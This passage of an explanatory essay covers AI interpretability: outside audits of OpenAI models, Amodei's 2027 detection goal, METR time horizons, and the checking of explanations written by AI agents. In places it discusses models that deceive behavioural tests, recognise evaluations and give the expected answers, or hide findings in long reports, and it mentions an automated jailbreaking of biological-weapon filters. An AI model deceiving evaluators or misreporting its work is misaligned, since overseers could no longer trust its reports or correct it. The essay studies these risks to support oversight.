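It isn't clear how much Goodfire will be able to see. OpenAI says assessors get what each evaluation needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Mother Jones calls the description of Goodfire's "deep access" the vaguest of the four. Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the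 relationships over time.

Goodfire's role also differs from that of an independent auditor. Apollo Research, which is also taking part, will test four specific claims, including that OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, and will publish two reports. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but the "primary audience" for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This may be the best arrangement for changing how OpenAI trains its models, since the people who can fix a fault will hear about it first, but it is less useful to outsiders who want to know whether the models are safe.

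Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. IT之家, citing The Information, says an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic has been an investor in Goodfire since 2025, though its $1 million stake is small by comparison.

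These are all plans, but Goodfire already has a reported result of the same kind on open models. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's published training data and tools to study preference training, which teaches a model from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how this training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader gains in ability. This goes further than the Sonnet 4.5 audit in one respect, because it connects a fault to training examples that developers can change.

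But it also raises the same difficulty as the auditing game. Goodfire had the full training data, so the result alone doesn't show how much depended on studying the model's internals. To show how much that contributes at OpenAI, Goodfire would have to publish a fault it found in the activations, evidence that OpenAI's usual monitoring and a search of the data had missed it, and an account of what OpenAI then did to the training run.

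## Anthropic's 2027 goal and the gap between explanation and capability

Finding a single fault that only a model's activations reveal would show that interpretability can help a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a much higher target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

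Amodei envisioned something like a medical scan, in which developers would check a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. They would then treat any problems with further training and scan the model again. He compared behavioural tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, and doubted that such tests could do this job alone, because a deceptive model would hide what they are meant to detect.

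Dario Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capability. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. By these forecasts, reliable diagnosis could arrive three to nine years after the AI that needs it. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

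To improve the odds, Amodei wanted more researchers in the field and a legal duty for companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He opposed making the scans compulsory, since nobody yet knew what a law should require. He also supported limits on chip exports to China. He argued that if these limits gave democracies a lead of a year or two, they could use part of that time to let interpretability mature.

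The goal is hard to check as he worded it. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year or the end. Checking "most" requires a list of the model's problems, which nobody has for a real model, and checking "reliably" requires a limit on misses and false alarms. An auditing game could supply both. The organisers could plant a different fault in each of 50 copies of a model, mix in 50 healthy copies, and ask auditors to find the faulty ones from the copies' activations. Auditors who found 30 would have detected most of the problems, but they would have missed two in five, and few people would call that reliable.

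### What Anthropic has promised since

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its public list of safety goals, doesn't mention the 2027 target. The closest commitment dates from February 2026 and was due on 1 October. In the surviving text, in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company said it would aim to use interpretability in its safety assessments so that it gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is much more modest than detecting most problems. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, but high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the methods to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

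On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the broader goal that contained this commitment, saying it wanted to think about which goals work best for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. It didn't say whether this evidence had revealed anything behavioural tests had missed. It also admitted it had tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended.

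Anthropic applied that standard to another part of the same goal. It had checked samples of its training data for conflicts with the document that sets out Claude's principles, found nothing that its existing reviews hadn't already caught, and stopped doing the check routinely. Its continued use of interpretability is a weak sign that its staff find the methods worthwhile. But the roadmap now has no dated goal that outsiders could use to judge how close the company is to Amodei's target, and nothing Anthropic has published comes close to showing that it will reach that target.

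Progress in AI capability appears closer to schedule than progress in interpretability. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields, including AI.

### How long explanations take to arrive

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it. One way to measure this gap is to count the months between a model's release and the first publication of a well-known explanation of it.

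| Explanation | Model | Model released | Work published | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for choosing a name | GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | 45 |
| Automatic neuron descriptions | GPT-2 XL | November 2019 | May 2023 | 42 |
| Components for multiple-choice answers | Chinchilla | March 2022 | July 2023 | 16 |
| Millions of SAE features | Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2 |
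| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 |
| Influential sentences in a chain of thought | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | June 2025 | 5 |
| Effects of test awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | September 2025 | 0 |
| Unspoken steps, read with the Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | July 2026 | 10 |
| Labels for most neurons | Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 |

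Almost four years after GPT-2 small was released, researchers published an explanation of the circuit it uses to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. Most recent explanations were published within a year of the model's release. Developers now study their own models before releasing them, so Anthropic could publish its audit of Sonnet 4.5 on the day of release.

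However, the table makes the field's progress look greater than it is, because it omits models that nobody has explained. Researchers also often explain models that are not the strongest available. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model when Anthropic traced its answers, and Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time it published the Jacobian lens.

The first explanation may also be wrong. InceptionV1 appeared in 2014, and researchers had described its cat-and-car neuron by 2017, but Cammarata did not give a better description until 2026. The delay in explaining that neuron was therefore three or twelve years, depending on which description counts.

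### Five seconds compared with twelve hours

A second measure compares the size of what researchers can explain with the size of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the latter with a figure it calls the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and records which tasks a model completes. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is:

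chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. In an invented example where h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person half an hour and 20% of tasks that take a person eight hours. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with two hours of work, or that the model takes two hours to do that work.

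The 2025 study put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated horizons of three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

The reasoning that researchers can trace has grown much less. In March 2025 the best-known example was the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and in July 2026 it was a question about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs. Both take two steps. If a person needs about five seconds to answer either one, o3's horizon was about 1,300 times as long as the reasoning that researchers could trace, and Opus 4.6's was about 8,600 times as long. The five seconds is a guess, but any figure gives the same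 6.5-fold increase if it is used for both years.

The time a task takes a person is a crude measure of how much a model computes. Some explanations also cover more than a single answer. Resampling, for instance, works on responses of several thousand tokens, but it identifies influential sentences without showing how the model produced them.

METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached roughly that limit. The limit exists because METR has few long tasks. After an expansion in January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. If a model completes most of those, METR has little evidence of where it would start to fail.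 METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Errors in the human completion times add further doubt. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might shorten the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but couldn't rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 making coffee in the real world.

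These doubts affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Even five hours, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, is 2.7 times o3's horizon. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a revised task set that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

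Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He points to data from inside OpenAI, where the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the gap is smaller than METR's figures imply. It is still widening, though more slowly, unless explanations have grown as fast as the horizon.

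### Why a short delay can hide a growing gap

The two measures seem to disagree, since delays have become shorter while the difference in size has grown. Part of the reason is that capability keeps rising during the delay. If the horizon doubles every T months and an explanation takes d months to arrive, the newest models' horizon grows in the meantime by a factor of:

growth during the delay = 2^(d/T)

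During a five-month delay, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.6 if it doubles every seven months, or 2.6 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The shorter delays are still an improvement, since at the older seven-month doubling rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 86 in the 45 months it took to explain GPT-2 small's circuit.

A constant factor can also mean a growing difference in hours. With the faster doubling, if researchers take five months to explain a model, its horizon is by then 38% of the newest model's. The same five-month delay means a difference of about 1.2 hours when the newest model can do two-hour tasks, and about 25 hours when it can do 40-hour tasks.

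The larger problem is that the delay ends as soon as researchers explain any part of what a model does. One model might take 100 steps to complete its longest task, and a later one 1,000. If researchers explain a single step of each after five months, the delay is the same, but the number of unexplained steps has grown from 99 to 999. The gap would close only if the amount of a model's behavior that researchers can explain grew faster than the models' abilities.

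### A warning from Horvitz and West

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, made a broader case in the journal *Science* in 2026. They argue that human understanding of AI is falling behind while AI's understanding of people keeps growing. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports two kinds of opacity that concern them:

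- Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and improve other AI systems. People can see that the results are better but not what produced them. Horvitz and West propose that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine.
- Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate mainly with each other and drift away from human language and patterns of reasoning. Here the proposal is to study groups of agents closely and encourage them to communicate in ways that people can follow.

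They also worry that models may recognise evaluations and give the answers evaluators expect, so they want tests that better resemble real use. Another concern is that people may gradually lose interest in understanding AI as they come to depend on it.

Horvitz and West want enough insight for meaningful oversight, not an explanation of every parameter. They think even partial understanding can help people catch risks before they become hard to undo. Amodei likewise says the race isn't all or nothing. Horvitz and West also raise a concern about communication between agents, which the delays and time horizons don't cover, because a full account of each model might not explain what a group of them does together. But their first proposal depends on systems giving accurate accounts of themselves, and Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't accurately explain how it added 36 and 59.

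### What might help explanation catch up

AI agents could do much of the interpretability work. Goodfire's agents have already tested and described neurons. Because agents can work on many neurons at once, the number of researchers would no longer limit how much of a model the field can label.

Automation has gone further in a related area of safety research. Anthropic built an automated system to jailbreak its filters against biological weapons, and compared it with members of the public competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the public contests had run for weeks or months.

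A jailbreak either gets past the filter or it doesn't, so a system can easily learn from its failures. Some interpretability tasks, such as predicting when a neuron will activate, have similarly clear results. But researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an explanation has left out something important. METR's November update included a similar task, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. For now, agents seem better at producing labels than at deciding what an investigation should look for.

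Automation also speeds up capability research. The same article mentions a heavily redacted METR study which claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. If agents halve both the delay before a model is explained (d) and the time capability takes to double (T), d/T stays the same, and models improve just as much during the delay. To narrow the gap, agents would have to speed up interpretability more than the rest of AI research.

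Interpretability might also get easier as models grow. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and thezvi quotes him saying that he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. One of his examples is a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Once a researcher has found a neuron this specific, it is easy to recognise what it represents. However, the best controlled evidence that size has this effect comes from an image classifier. Larger language models also need more neurons for each token, so researchers may have more neurons to account for in each answer, even if each neuron is easier to understand.

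A third possibility is to design models that are readable from the start. Barez and colleagues' survey covers training methods that keep most features, weights or attention connections inactive, as well as designs that replace some of a transformer's basic operations. With fewer active connections, a model's parts can combine in fewer ways, so researchers have less to untangle.

The most encouraging result from 2026 is Cammarata's improved version of InceptionV1, because it became more readable through changes designers had made for other reasons. Readability might therefore sometimes come without a trade-off. But nobody has shown that a language model designed to be readable can match a frontier model at a similar price.

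Developers would also need a reason to build an interpretable model. Amodei suggests a commercial one, since the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. A bank might accept a weaker model to be able to explain its decisions, but a company competing to build the strongest coding agent probably wouldn't.

### Checking explanations that AI agents write

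If AI agents write most of the explanations, people will have to decide how much to trust those explanations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has about 459,000 neurons. Someone who spent five minutes checking each neuron's description would need about 38,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work, and would end up with only a label for each neuron. Tracing how the neurons combine takes far longer. If an agent wrote a hypothetical million tokens during a week-long task, analyzing them at an hour per token would take one person about 500 years of full-time work.

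People can check a sample instead. If they examined 400 descriptions and found 20 mistakes, they could estimate that 5% of all the descriptions were wrong, give or take about two percentage points. The full set would then contain around 23,000 faulty descriptions, and people wouldn't know where most of them were. This might not matter if the mistakes were scattered at random, but it would matter a great deal if they were concentrated in the neurons that a model uses to mislead people, which may be among the hardest to describe.

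A second AI system could check every description, but it might find the same wrong ones plausible, especially if both systems learned from similar data. If the agents were untrustworthy, they could leave out what their developers most needed to know, or hide it more easily in longer reports.

The safest checks are those that don't depend on whether an explanation sounds right. One such check could require an agent to predict the effects of an intervention before anyone carries it out, on inputs chosen by people or an unrelated system. Compact proofs are stricter because they guard against wrong explanations from any source, but so far they work only for very small networks.
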